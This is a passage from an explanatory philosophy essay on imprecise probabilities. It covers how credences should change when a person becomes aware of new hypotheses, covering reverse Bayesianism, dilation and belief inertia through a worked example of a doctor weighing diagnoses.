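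Grant and colleagues recommend that she keep the whole range of those results. Their average is almost certainly wrong for her own country, which belongs to some particular type. If she weighted each foreign trial by how similar she thinks that country is to hers, the weights would be guesses, and a colleague with different guesses would have no reason to accept her conclusion.

In their numbers, compliance and household size are related, since large traditional families are more inclined to follow official advice. People comply with probability 3/11 if households are small and 9/13 if they are large. The campaign therefore succeeds with probability 3/11 + (8/11 × 1/2) = 7/11, or about 0.64, given small households, and with probability 9/13 × 1/2 = 9/26, or about 0.35, given large ones. As long as the policy-maker overlooks household size, her credence in success covers everything between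 these figures. When she thinks of it and learns that households are small with probability 11/24, she can average:

(11/24 × 7/11) + (13/24 × 9/26) = 23/48, or about 0.48

The range has shrunk to a point because no relevant factor remains undiscovered. If she had still been unaware of other factors, part of the range could have remained. Each newly discovered proposition halves the number of ways the overlooked ones could turn out, and replaces pairs of functions in the set with the average of each pair.

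The discovery also changes her choice. Her alternative to the campaign is a quarantine, which works with probability 4/5. If a successful campaign has utility 1, a successful quarantine 1/2 and an uncontrolled epidemic 0, the quarantine has expected utility 0.4. While she overlooks household size, the campaign is worth 0.35 under the maxmin rule, so she orders the quarantine. Once she has thought of household size, the campaign is worth 0.48 and she prefers it. Grant and colleagues see her earlier caution as an instance of the precautionary principle.

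The construction makes the policy-maker imprecise about whether people will comply, although the story supposes she knows her population well enough to give an unambiguous probability. Compliance also depends on household size, so its probability ranges from 3/11 to 9/13 across her set, while the true value is 1/2. Overlooking a factor therefore makes her imprecise about everything correlated with it, even where she has good data.

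The two theories disagree mainly about when a person has a single prior. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid assume she has one before the discovery and ask how it could be extended, so ambiguity can arise only afterwards. Grant and colleagues assume she has one once she has nothing left to discover, and they work backwards from there, so ambiguity belongs to the earlier stages. They also assume that awareness grows by splitting old states into finer ones, as household size splits each combination of compliance and success. They set aside people who wrongly treat some possible states as impossible, as the doctor did when her credences in A and B added up to 1.

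To apply their model to her, we must suppose that "neither A nor B" was always among her states. If C is true, that state has probability 1, and if C is false, A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. Her set before she thought of C would then contain every weighted average of these two probability functions. Across the set, A would range from 0 to 0.6 and B from 0 to 0.4, with the ratio of A to B fixed at 1.5 wherever it is defined. Wenmackers and Romeijn reach the same set by leaving the catch-all's prior unspecified.

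Her credences after thinking of C depend on what else she has overlooked. If she has overlooked nothing else, π\* gives C a single probability. If she is also unaware of some factor that affects how often C produces an odd blood count, C could have a probability of 0.05 with the factor present and 0.3 with it absent. If the factor doesn't affect the ratio of A to B, her new set is the one she chose, with A from 0.42 to 0.57 and B from 0.28 to 0.38. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid's conditions rule out this set. Grant and colleagues' model allows it, but on their account she should never have given A a credence of exactly 0.6, because C was a possibility all along and her opinion should have been vaguer then than it is now.

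This diagnosis is attractive, but it doesn't help the doctor much in finding the limits. The policy-maker could measure household sizes and find the proportion of small households. The doctor has no comparable source for π\*(C), or for its value given a factor she can't name. Grant and colleagues point out that coherence is testable in principle, because once a person is fully aware we can elicit her probabilities and work out what her earlier sets should have been. But that would test the doctor's past opinions, when she needs to test her current ones.

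### Learning more about a new possibility

Neither theory explains how a vague opinion about a new possibility becomes precise as someone observes more cases. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2022), in *Learning under unawareness*, model someone who repeats an experiment and discovers new outcomes by observing them. At each stage she is aware of finitely many actions and outcomes, and has a placeholder for any outcome she has not yet seen. A state specifies the outcome each known action would have.

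Suppose she knows of one treatment and one outcome, recovery. She has two states, "recovery" and "something else". If the next patient develops a rash, "something else" splits into "rash" and a new "something else", giving her three states. If she had instead learned of a second treatment that could also lead to recovery, each original state would have split in two according to what the second treatment would do, giving her four. Discovering both the rash and the second treatment would give her nine.

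She starts with a very large family of priors, an imprecise version of the Dirichlet process, which is a standard statistical prior over probability distributions. The family is meant to represent almost complete ignorance, including about how the results of different treatments are correlated. She conditions every member on the trials she has seen. The lower and upper probabilities of a newly observed outcome are far apart at first and get closer as she observes more trials. She can therefore be nearly precise about recovery, which she has seen a thousand times, and vague about the rash she first saw yesterday. She keeps the placeholder on her list, so she never rules out further surprises.

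Here ambiguity arises on discovery, as Dominiak and Tserenjigmid allow, and declines with data. In the epidemic example, it declined on discovery. These results are compatible because the discoveries differ in kind. Household size explained variation in results that the policy-maker had already seen, whereas a first case of rash does not explain earlier results and adds an outcome that has been observed only once.

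The learning model assumes that, given the results so far, the next trial and the one after it have the same probability distribution. This would fail if the clinic could predict that next winter's patients will differ from this month's. A greater obstacle for the doctor is that people in the model discover outcomes by seeing them. It has no step for acquiring a new hypothesis just by thinking, as she did when she thought of C in the evening with no new test results. The model would describe how her interval should narrow if the clinic began to record confirmed cases of C and how often they came with an odd blood count.

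### Doubt about the old prior

Reverse Bayesianism also has the person keep the old ratio without re-examining it. Schipper finds this puzzling, because she formed her prior using a list of possibilities that has turned out to be defective. In his alternative, she can have second-order beliefs, which are probabilities she assigns to the priors she might hold. Before the discovery, she adopts the prior with the highest second-order probability. Afterward, for each prior, she considers all the extensions that satisfy reverse Bayesianism and divides the prior's second-order probability among them. She then adopts the extension with the largest share.

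This can make her abandon a prior she was nearly sure of. Suppose she has a second-order probability of 0.9 for a prior that gives a proposition p a probability of 1/2, and 0.1 for one that gives it 2/3. She adopts the first because it is more probable. Then she becomes aware of another proposition, q. She can think of ten ways of extending her favoured prior, with probabilities for q from 0 to 0.9, and she divides her 0.9 equally among them, so each gets 0.09. She can think of only one way of extending the other prior, and it keeps the 0.1. That extension is now the most probable, so she adopts it, and her probability for p rises from 1/2 to 2/3 although she has learned nothing about p. If she can think of a hundred extensions of her favoured prior, the same thing happens even if she began 99 per cent sure of it.

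The agent in Schipper's example seems to an observer to violate reverse Bayesianism, but she has followed it for every prior and for her second-order beliefs. Schipper offers the example as both a criticism and a generalisation of the rule. He thinks the ordinary rule suits minor discoveries, and that his version may suit transformative experiences and ideas, which can lead a person to reconsider her prior.

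His example probably does not capture this. She abandons the favoured prior because of how many of its extensions she happens to distinguish. If she had considered eight probabilities for q instead of ten, each of these extensions would have received 0.1125 and she would have kept her old opinion about p. A discovery that shook her confidence in the prior should change its second-order probability, but under Schipper's rule the total for each prior's extensions stays the same. Her opinion about p jumps because she adopts the single most probable function and discards the rest. If she averaged the functions by their second-order probabilities, p would have a probability of about 0.52 before and after the discovery. If she kept them all as a credal set, p would range from 1/2 to 2/3 before and after, however many extensions she distinguished.

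## Whether a new hypothesis should unsettle old opinions

So far the doctor has made room for C by lowering her credences in A and B by the same proportion, which keeps A one and a half times as probable as B. But a new hypothesis sometimes bears on which of the old ones is more likely, and then she should not keep their ratio. If she cannot tell how C bears on A and B, she may have to compare A and B less precisely.

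### New possibilities that change an old ratio

Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him, a possibility he had not thought of.

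Suppose he had given an affair a credence of 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and now thinks a party as likely as not. If there is no party, his old credences stand. If there is one, he gives an affair only 0.1. His new credence in an affair is

(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45

and his credence in friendship is 0.55. He used to think an affair four times as probable as friendship and now thinks it slightly less probable, which seems perfectly reasonable. Reverse Bayesianism would forbid it.

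Refinement can have the same effect. In another of their examples, someone going to a foreign-language film expects either a thriller or a comedy. She then realises that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. She expects easy dialogue because she knows that the cinema's owner is a simple-minded man. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so her credence in a thriller rises relative to her credence in a comedy.

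One could object that she is only correcting sloppy reasoning, because she knew about the owner all along. Steele and Stefánsson reply in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked a link, which the new possibility supplied. They also deny that such cases involve two events, where awareness first grows without changing the ratio and she then learns something separate that changes it. The second event would be hard to explain, since she learns nothing more after the new possibility occurs to her.

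### Two cases with the same form

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no formal restriction can specify which old ratios should survive. In her first example, a guest is staying in the flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears singing from the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If every old ratio had to survive, "Bob" and "a tenant" would stay equally probable, leaving nothing for the other tenant. The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal, say at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2, which raises her credence that the singer is a tenant to 0.6.

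Suppose that someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and the guest believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. She then realises that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If she lowered both credences to make room for Stonehenge, as she did in the flat, she would give heads 0.4, the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.2. She would then expect a fair coin to land tails 60 per cent of the time. She should instead leave heads at 0.5 and take the credence for Stonehenge from the lion alone.

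Her old credences had the same structure in both cases, so a rule that uses only those credences cannot give the right answer in both. The doctor could be in either position. Suppose a reliable test had put the chance of an infection at 40 per cent, and B was the only infection on her list. If C is also an infection, she should take its credence from B. If she gave C 0.1, A would stay at 0.6 and B would fall to 0.3, making A twice as probable as B.

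Mahtani thinks the answer depends on attitudes people already have to possibilities they have not consciously considered. A guest on her first visit to what looks like communal accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, whereas a close friend who had often stayed in the same flat would be astonished. Since neither had thought of another tenant, the difference in surprise suggests that they were already disposed to treat the possibility differently. Such a disposition could help the doctor if she learned about C in medical school, because she may have thought of it all along as, say, a rare disease that looks like A. If she has only just worked out that a disease like C could exist, she may have no such attitude, and Mahtani does not claim that her account covers radically new concepts.

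### The restricted principle

Steele and Stefánsson proposed in a draft that an old ratio should survive whenever the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison. The coin is a counterexample. Heads and the lion are both impossible if the coin lands with Stonehenge up, so Stonehenge counts as irrelevant to them, but their ratio should still change. In their book, they credit Mahtani with prompting a revision, Restricted Reverse Bayesianism, under which A and B keep their old ratio if two conditions hold. First, given that one of the new possibilities is true, A and B must either both have probability zero or stand in their old ratio. Second, given that one of the old possibilities is true, A and B must each have their old probability. The coin case fails the second condition. If Stonehenge has a credence of 0.1 and the lion 0.4, the probability of the lion given heads or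 the lion is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, down from 0.5.

The two conditions logically entail that the ratio stays the same, so Steele and Stefánsson say that the principle is not a substantive norm. It describes cases in which this happens, but a person has to judge for herself whether she is in one. The doctor meets the condition about new possibilities automatically, because C excludes both A and B. To meet the other condition, she must still give A 0.6 and B 0.4 on the supposition that the patient does not have C, but she wanted to know whether she should do that. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could ever refuse to keep those conditional credences when her awareness grows by expansion, as the doctor's did.

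### What the arguments for conditioning imply

In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) adapts six of philosophers' arguments for conditioning on new evidence to cases where someone becomes aware of a new hypothesis. He finds that the adapted arguments support three different norms.

Two of the arguments compare plans for updating by how well a person expects to do if she follows them, either in her decisions or in the accuracy of her credences. To compare plans for awareness growth this way, she would need credences about how her awareness might grow. But once she considers a particular way it might grow, it has already grown in that way. She therefore can't calculate an expected value for each plan, so these arguments don't rule out any plan. Pettigrew calls the resulting norm Anything Goes.

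Another two show that some plans guarantee a loss of money or accuracy. A person avoids this if her present credences are a weighted average of the ones she might adopt later. This norm is called the Weak Reflection Principle, and it allows some very odd plans. The doctor could plan to raise her credence in A from 0.6 to 0.9 if she thinks of one new diagnosis, so long as she also plans to lower it to 0.3 if she thinks of another.

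The remaining arguments recommend whatever new credences do best by the lights of the old ones. When awareness grows by refinement, the old credences recommend themselves, and the result is Conservatism, on which a person keeps every credence she had. Pettigrew considers this too strict. Imagine someone who has no information about her friend Jan's politics and gives 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. He thinks she could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which would make a liberal twice as probable as a centrist. (This is plausible only because she has nothing but the list of positions to go on. If she had polling data on liberals, she would have no reason to move.)

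In cases of expansion, the doctor's old credences cover only some of the possibilities, so she cannot use them to work out what to expect. These last arguments therefore also permit anything, and none of the six arguments requires her to keep the ratio of A to B at 1.5 or to give it up.

### A range for the ratio of A to B

Whether the doctor should keep the ratio seems to depend on how she arrived at it. Suppose she bases it on 100 similar patients at the hospital where she trained, in a region where C is more common. She recorded 60 of them as having A and 40 as having B. She had never considered C, so she must have recorded any patient who had it under A or B. She now thinks that up to 20 of the 60 and up to 10 of the 40 may have had C. She cannot check the ratio at her present clinic, because its records count cases of C but do not distinguish A from B.

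If 20 of the patients she recorded under A had C, and none of those under B did, she saw 40 cases each of A and B, a ratio of 1. If instead 10 of the patients under B had C, and none of those under A did, she saw 60 cases of A and 30 of B, a ratio of 2. The ratio is 1.5 only if she made the same proportion of mistakes in both groups, and she has no evidence that she did. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes the evidential view as holding that a credal set should include every function compatible with the evidence. On that view, she should admit the whole range of ratios from 1 to 2.

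Write r for the ratio and c for C's credence. Each member of her set now has the form

P(A) = (1 − c) × r/(1 + r), P(B) = (1 − c) × 1/(1 + r), P(C) = c

and if she combines every r from 1 to 2 with every c from 0.05 to 0.3, she gets the ranges in the right-hand column.

| | Ratio fixed at 1.5 | Ratio from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Credence in B | 0.28 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.475 |
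| Credence in A, given that the patient does not have C | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.67 |

The last row matters most. If the ratio between her credences in A and B stayed fixed, a test that excluded C would return her credence in A to 0.6. Now the same test would leave it anywhere from 0.5 to 0.67, so thinking of C has made her less sure how A compares with B, even if C is false. Evidence can also widen a credence, though she has acquired none here.

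She can still judge A at least as probable as B, since this holds on every member of her set. But suppose she can give only one treatment, and that treating a patient for B, if he has it, does 1.2 times as much good as treating him for A, if he has that. If she held A to be 1.5 times as probable as B, she would treat for A, whatever credence she gave C. With the wider set, treating for A has the higher expected benefit on some members, and treating for B has it on others.

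### How far the doubt should spread

The simplest argument for widening is that the surprise itself is evidence that her list of diagnoses was poor. Schipper made this kind of complaint about reverse Bayesianism, and Pettigrew offers an explanation of how the loss of confidence happens. He thinks a person's old credences have authority over her new ones only while she still sees the world through them. New evidence seldom changes this, because she has usually considered beforehand that she might get it. But a new possibility takes her by surprise, and she may realise that she formed her credences with an incomplete picture of how things could be.

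However, a poor list is not in itself a reason to doubt the ratio. If the doctor overlooked C, she has probably overlooked other diagnoses too, and she should keep more credence in reserve for them. But she can take that reserve from A and B in proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The reason to doubt the ratio is that unnoticed cases of C could have distorted her count.

The argument for insulating old opinions is that otherwise a few new ideas would leave her with very few opinions. Suppose she thinks of another disease that could account for as many of her patients as C could. The ratio would then run from 0.5 to 3, and she could no longer say whether A or B was more probable. With a third such disease it would run from 0 to 6, and at the lower end all 60 of her diagnoses of A would have been wrong. She would have got there in one evening without learning anything about the patient,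 while a less imaginative colleague with the same 100 patients would still be sure that the ratio was 1.5.

She can prevent this by setting an upper limit on how many mistakes she might have made in total. If she has good reason to think that she misdiagnosed at most 20 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, whatever those patients really had, the ratio stays between 1 and 2 however many diseases she thinks of. But she could have made the same estimate before she thought of C, as could any doctor who knows that she sometimes gets a diagnosis wrong. On this view, the ratio should have been imprecise from the start rather than exactly 1.5, and thinking of C only made her notice this. Her colleague's opinion is too precise for the same reason.

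The doctor also needs a way to tell which opinions to leave alone. Pettigrew observes that people tend to lose confidence in a credence when they realise they would have arrived at a different one if they had been aware of the new possibility from the start. Someone who realises that Jan might be a leftist will reconsider Jan's politics but not the number of white rhinos left in the wild. Pettigrew offers this as a description and denies that any norm governs when a credence should keep its authority, but it still seems a sensible test for the doctor. Her opinion about A and B fails the test because she would have diagnosed some of those 100 patients differently.

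Steele and Stefánsson are more doubtful that anyone can say which opinions a new hypothesis should unsettle. In their model, a person's possibilities are combinations of answers to all the questions she has considered, so a new question changes every one of them, and there is no clear boundary between the credences it affects and the rest. This is a good reason not to expect a formal rule for insulation, but it does not show that opinions about rhinos should be unsettled. Adding "and Jan is a leftist" to a possibility about rhinos gives nobody a reason to think that possibility more or less likely.

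Insulation is easiest to justify when a person has positive grounds for thinking that the new possibility is neutral. In an example from *Unforeseen Evidence*, a patient hears that one of the diseases he might have comes in two variants. The news does not favour either of the other two diseases over the other, so their relative probability should not change, even if both become more probable. The doctor would have similar grounds if a laboratory had confirmed all 100 of her diagnoses, because no cases of C could then be hidden among them.

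More often she will have no idea whether a new hypothesis is neutral. It seems reasonable for her to keep an old ratio until she can say how the hypothesis might have misled her about it, and then to widen the ratio only as far as that explanation allows. If at most one of the 100 patients could have had C, the ratio would have to lie between 59/40 and 60/39, or roughly 1.48 and 1.54. This policy doesn't protect her old ratios from sceptical hypotheses such as Descartes' demon, which could have misled her about everything. Pettigrew accepts that someone who takes such a hypothesis seriously for the first time may lose confidence in all her credences at once.

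## Dilation, or evidence that widens a credence

The doctor's opinion about A and B became vaguer when she thought of C, before she had learned anything about the patient. Evidence can also make a credence vaguer, and sometimes a person can tell in advance that it will, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Statisticians and philosophers call this dilation, and some critics think it refutes the idea of credal sets.

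Take a question with several possible answers, exactly one of which is true, and write low(X) and high(X) for the lower and upper probabilities of X. The question dilates X if, for every answer E,

low(X | E) < low(X) ≤ high(X) < high(X | E)

Whatever the answer, the new interval contains the old one and extends past it at both ends. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) call this strict dilation in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, to distinguish it from a weaker kind in which an end may stay where it was.

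### A fair coin and a new diagnosis

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Roger White. In an adapted version, the doctor knows less about C than before, so her interval for it runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A pathologist who knows whether the patient has C paints over both sides of a fair coin. He writes the true statement, "C" or "not C", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He then tosses the coin in front of the doctor, and it lands with "C" facing up.

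She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the patient has C. Consider a member of her set that gives C a credence of x. The coin is fair whether or not the patient has C, so this member gave 0.5x to "heads and C" and 0.5(1 − x) to "tails and not C". Those are the two ways for "C" to land face up, and therefore

P(heads | "C" up) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

If "not C" had landed face up, the answer would have been 1 − x.

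| Credence in C | Heads before the toss | Heads if "C" lands up | Heads if "not C" lands up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Every member assigns heads exactly 0.5 before the toss. After the toss, her credence in heads runs from 0.2 to 0.8, whichever side lands up. In White's own version, the person knows nothing about the proposition on the coin, and her credence in heads widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

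### When a question dilates a credence

*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman 1993) contains the basic results, which relate dilation to correlation. On a given member, an answer is positively correlated with X if learning it would raise the probability of X, and negatively correlated if learning it would lower that probability. If a question dilates X, then for each answer, X and the answer are negatively correlated on any member that gives X its lowest probability after that answer, and positively correlated on any member that gives X its highest. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, then for each answer it includes a member on which X and the answer are independent.

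These conditions are necessary for dilation but not sufficient. Dilation is guaranteed if, for each answer, X and that answer are negatively correlated under some member that gives X its lowest *present* probability, and positively correlated under some member that gives X its highest present probability. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, proposed a single condition as both necessary and sufficient, but Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, found cases where it fails.

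There is no gap when X starts with a precise credence, as heads does, because every member then gives X the same probability, which is both the lowest and the highest. A question dilates a precise credence in X exactly when each answer raises the probability of X on some members and lowers it on others.

The doctor's original interval for C, from 0.05 to 0.3, fails this test. Every member makes C less probable than not, so on every member "C" landing up is evidence against heads. Her credence in heads would fall to between 0.05 and 0.3 if "C" landed up and rise to between 0.7 and 0.95 if "not C" landed up. Neither interval contains 0.5, so her credence moves without dilating. But it still goes from an exact number to an interval 0.25 wide in either case, so an objection to foreseeable loss of precision would apply here too.

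### Hypotheses of unknown relevance

In the coin case the doctor knows exactly how C is connected to the toss. More often, she will not know how a new hypothesis is connected to the outcome she is predicting. Suppose that in a large trial half the patients with A recovered within a week on the standard drug, so her credence that her next patient with A will recover that quickly on the drug is 0.5. It then occurs to her that a certain gene variant might affect how well the drug works. Half of all patients carry the variant, but nobody has compared carriers with non-carriers.

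The trial fixes only the average, so if carriers recover with probability 0.5 + d, non-carriers must recover with probability 0.5 − d. If she admits every d from −0.2 to 0.2, a genetic test will widen her credence in recovery to between 0.3 and 0.7, whether the result is positive or negative. (If only one patient in ten carried the variant, a negative result would widen it much less, to between about 0.48 and 0.52.) Pedersen and Wheeler discuss an example with the same structure, in which the second of two coin tosses may depend in some unknown way on the first, and they think dilation is reasonable.

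If she knew that the variant could only make the drug less effective, d would lie between −0.2 and 0. Carriers would then have a chance of recovery between 0.3 and 0.5, non-carriers would have one between 0.5 and 0.7, and the test would not dilate her credence. Her credence dilates because she doesn't know the direction of the effect. She is especially likely not to know it when nobody had considered the hypothesis, because people collect statistics on the possibilities they have thought of. She could learn from the trial how many patients recovered, but not how many carriers did.

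Comparing the two groups may narrow the credence, but more data does not always help. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds dilation even in the limit of large samples in certain models that use a set of priors.

### The case against dilating

Learning is supposed to reduce ignorance, or at worst leave it unchanged, so it seems odd that the doctor can know before the toss that she will be less definite about heads afterwards. It seems odder still because the reverse cannot happen. If a question has finitely many answers, they cannot all narrow a credence to somewhere inside its old interval. The member of the set with the highest credence in X has a current credence that is a weighted average of its possible later ones, so after at least one answer its credence in X must be at least as high as before.

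White's main argument is that this oddity leads to an inconsistency. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle is roughly that if a person knows what her credence will be tomorrow, and expects to reach it rationally and without forgetting anything, she should have that credence today. The doctor knows that her credence in heads will run from 0.2 to 0.8. By reflection, it should already run from 0.2 to 0.8, but she knows the coin is fair, so it should be 0.5.

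I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, a precise Bayesian always expects to do at least as well if she looks at free evidence before deciding. Dilation means that this can fail for someone with imprecise credences. Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before the doctor sees the result, the ticket is worth 0.5 on every member of her set, so she would buy it. Afterwards its lowest value is 0.2, so if she follows the maxmin rule she will refuse it whichever side is up. She therefore seems to have a reason not to look, or even to pay to avoid looking, so dilation is a problem for her planning as well as her opinions.

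### Is the toss irrelevant?

The puzzle gets much of its force from the feeling that a toss labelled with a claim she knows little about cannot be evidence about the coin. That feeling is just as strong when her credence in C is precise, where it is plainly mistaken. If she gives C a credence of 0.175 and sees "C" land up, her credence in heads must drop to 0.175. The result is irrelevant to heads only if she gives C a credence of exactly 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar suggestion from Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum, that the case seems strange because people have poor intuitions about learning an "if and only if".

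The Encyclopedia also describes a group of colleagues who have precise credences. They agree that the coin is fair but give C different credences between 0.2 and 0.8. After the toss they will disagree about heads, and none of them has made a mistake. If their disagreement is reasonable, it is hard to see why one person who can't choose between their opinions should be more definite than the group.

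These replies work at least as well when C is new. The doctor could ignore the toss only if she gave C a credence of exactly 0.5, and she has no grounds for doing that. The drawback is that her limits of 0.2 and 0.8 for C were guesses, and they now also limit her credence about a coin she understood perfectly well. But someone who guessed a single number for C would also have had to apply that guess to the coin.

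### Joyce's reply to the reflection argument

James Joyce denies that the doctor ends up with the same opinion about heads whichever side lands up. As the table shows, a member that assigns 0.8 to C ends up assigning heads 0.8 in one case and 0.2 in the other. The two cases produce different sets of credence functions, even though the final interval for heads is the same in both. Joyce calls the resulting states complementary.

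Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, replies that a difference of this kind does not normally excuse anyone from reflection. In his example, Mark can't remember who came to his party. Jill will tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or that Amanda and Carl were. In Topey's numbers, either message will raise Mark's credence that Amanda came from 0.3 to 0.5. It will also tie Amanda's presence to a different guest in each case, but that gives him no reason to wait until tomorrow before changing his mind. (If the guests came independently and Jill picks at random when both messages are true, the figure should be about 0.43. It is still the same for both messages, so the example works.)

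Topey is right that the mere difference between the two sets does not settle the question. The better defence is that reflection holds for Mark because his present credence must be the average of his later ones, weighted by how probable he thinks each message is. Each member of the doctor's set obeys the same law, so none violates reflection. For example, the member with C at 0.8 assigns equal probability to its credence in heads moving to 0.8 or to 0.2, and the average is 0.5. White needs a further principle about intervals, which the averaging law does not support.

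The doctor's original interval shows how such a principle can go wrong. Her credence in C runs from 0.05 to 0.3, so her later credence in heads will run either from 0.05 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.95. Averaging the two lower ends, and then the two upper ends, gives a present interval from 0.375 to 0.625, although every member gives heads exactly 0.5. The calculation fails because it averages 0.05 from one member with 0.7 from another.

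In Topey's second argument, the doctor's credence in heads equals her credence in C after "C" lands up, and her credence in not-C after "not C" lands up. If Joyce says that her credence in heads differs between the two cases, then these credences in C and not-C must differ too. Since the toss is no evidence about C, they must have differed from the start, even though both intervals run from 0.2 to 0.8. But a defender of credal sets can accept this. The doctor is undecided between C and not-C, as she was between C and a six on the die, rather than confident that they are equally probable. Matching intervals do not make her attitudes to C and not-C the same.

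Topey concludes that a defender of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject reflection or accept precise credences. The averaging law gives a reason to reject reflection for intervals but keep it for members, and that reason does not depend on how long the doctor has known about C. Before she thought of C, she could not have foreseen this dilation, because she could not have considered the question on the coin.

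The same point explains part of the trouble with free evidence. Someone whose credences matched a single member would want to see the toss before betting on heads or tails, unless her credence in C was exactly 0.5, when seeing it would make no difference to her. If her credence in C was 0.8, she would bet on the outcome the upward label implies if C is true, and if it was 0.2, she would bet on the other outcome. So even among the members for which the evidence is useful, the best way to use it depends on the member. According to the Encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that part of Good's theorem can be saved for imprecise credences, but the doctor who refuses the ticket still needs a decision rule that lets her benefit.

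### Proper and improper dilation

Pedersen and Wheeler defend dilation in some cases and try to remove it in others. They call it proper if the credal set correctly represents what the person knows about how the two matters are related, and improper if the set leaves out some of that knowledge. A proper dilation is useful as a warning that there may be an interaction she doesn't understand. This defence suits the gene variant well, because the doctor knows nothing that would rule out an effect in either direction. Her wide credence after the test is a good reason to have someone compare carriers with non-carriers.

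They take a different view of White's coin case, which they present as two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias, and an announcement of whether they landed the same way. They agree with Joyce that the announcement and the fair coin are dependent, but they think a person can still treat the announcement as irrelevant to the fair coin and keep a credence of 0.5. This is possible because, for credal sets, one thing can be irrelevant to a second even when the second is relevant to the first.

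To show that staying at 0.5 does no harm, they imagine repeated even-money bets on how the fair coin landed. The bets pay out only when the two coins match. If the person picks heads or tails by tossing a third coin, also fair, she breaks even on average whatever the second coin's bias.

The bets do not establish much, because a random guess breaks even at these odds whatever evidence she has. Someone who knew that the second coin landed heads nine times in ten would also break even by guessing at random, but she would be wasting what she knew. Pedersen and Wheeler themselves say that random guessing has no expected loss in the two-toss example, where they think there is no evidence for ignoring the first toss.

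In the doctor's case, each member's credence in heads after "C" lands up equals its credence in C, so to keep heads at 0.5 on every member, she would have to give C exactly 0.5. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid this by constructing one set for the effect of the announcement on the coin and another for the effect of the coin on the announcement. That may be defensible for someone who knows that the announcement is irrelevant, but a person who has only just thought of C does not know this, so this part of their reply fails for her.

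### Changing the rule or the set

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two more strategies: changing the updating rule and allowing only credal sets that cannot dilate.

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one of the reasons for studying rules other than conditioning each member. One obvious alternative also drops the members that predicted the evidence badly, but it would not help the doctor, because every member gave "C" landing up the same probability, 0.5. Henry Kyburg's theory avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, so she could keep using the trial's figure of 0.5 after a positive genetic test. But she could then overlook the possibility that carriers might fare much worse than average. New rules can also create new problems. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*,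 Gong and Meng find that competing rules for imprecise models can lead to incompatible conclusions, and that their problems include sure loss as well as dilation.

Restricting the set is even harder to justify for a new hypothesis. Seidenfeld and Wasserman identify some sets around a uniform distribution that are immune to dilation, so the restriction is possible. To keep White's coin from dilating her credence in heads, the doctor could let her credence in C range from 0.2 to 0.45, but not from 0.2 to 0.55. She would then have to judge C more likely false than true just to protect her opinion about a coin. With the gene variant, she would have to decide whether it helps or hinders the drug, when her difficulty is that nobody knows.

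If she rejects both strategies, she needs to limit how far dilation could spread. Almost any fact about a patient, such as his birth month, might in principle help or hinder his recovery. If she admitted a wide range of effects for every such fact, she would soon have no precise credences left. She can keep the range for birth months close to zero, because hospitals have long recorded dates of birth and somebody would probably have noticed a large effect. Nobody has had the chance to notice an effect of the variant, so she has to limit d by asking how a gene could plausibly change the way the drug works. Admitting every value of d is not a safe choice, because an interval that wide may never narrow again.

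## How wide the interval for a new or unspecified hypothesis should be

The doctor can say what C is, so she can judge how well it fits the patient's blood count. She can't do this for "something else", the catch-all for every diagnosis she still hasn't thought of, because she doesn't know what it predicts. She may want an interval for each, but limits that work for C can therefore fail for the catch-all.

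### Intervals too wide to learn from

Suppose a new test gives a result that is three times as probable if the patient has C as if he doesn't. The odds on C triple on every member of her set, so her interval moves from [0.05, 0.3] to [0.14, 0.56]. It widens because credences near the middle of the scale move further than credences near the bottom. More results of this kind eventually narrow it, and after five in all it is [0.93, 0.99].

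If she had admitted every credence in C between 0 and 1, the result would not have changed the interval, an effect philosophers call inertia. Each member's credence would still rise, but a lower one would rise to replace it. The member that gave C 0.25 would now give it 0.5, and the one that gave it 0.1 would now give it 0.25. A hundred more results would not change the interval either.

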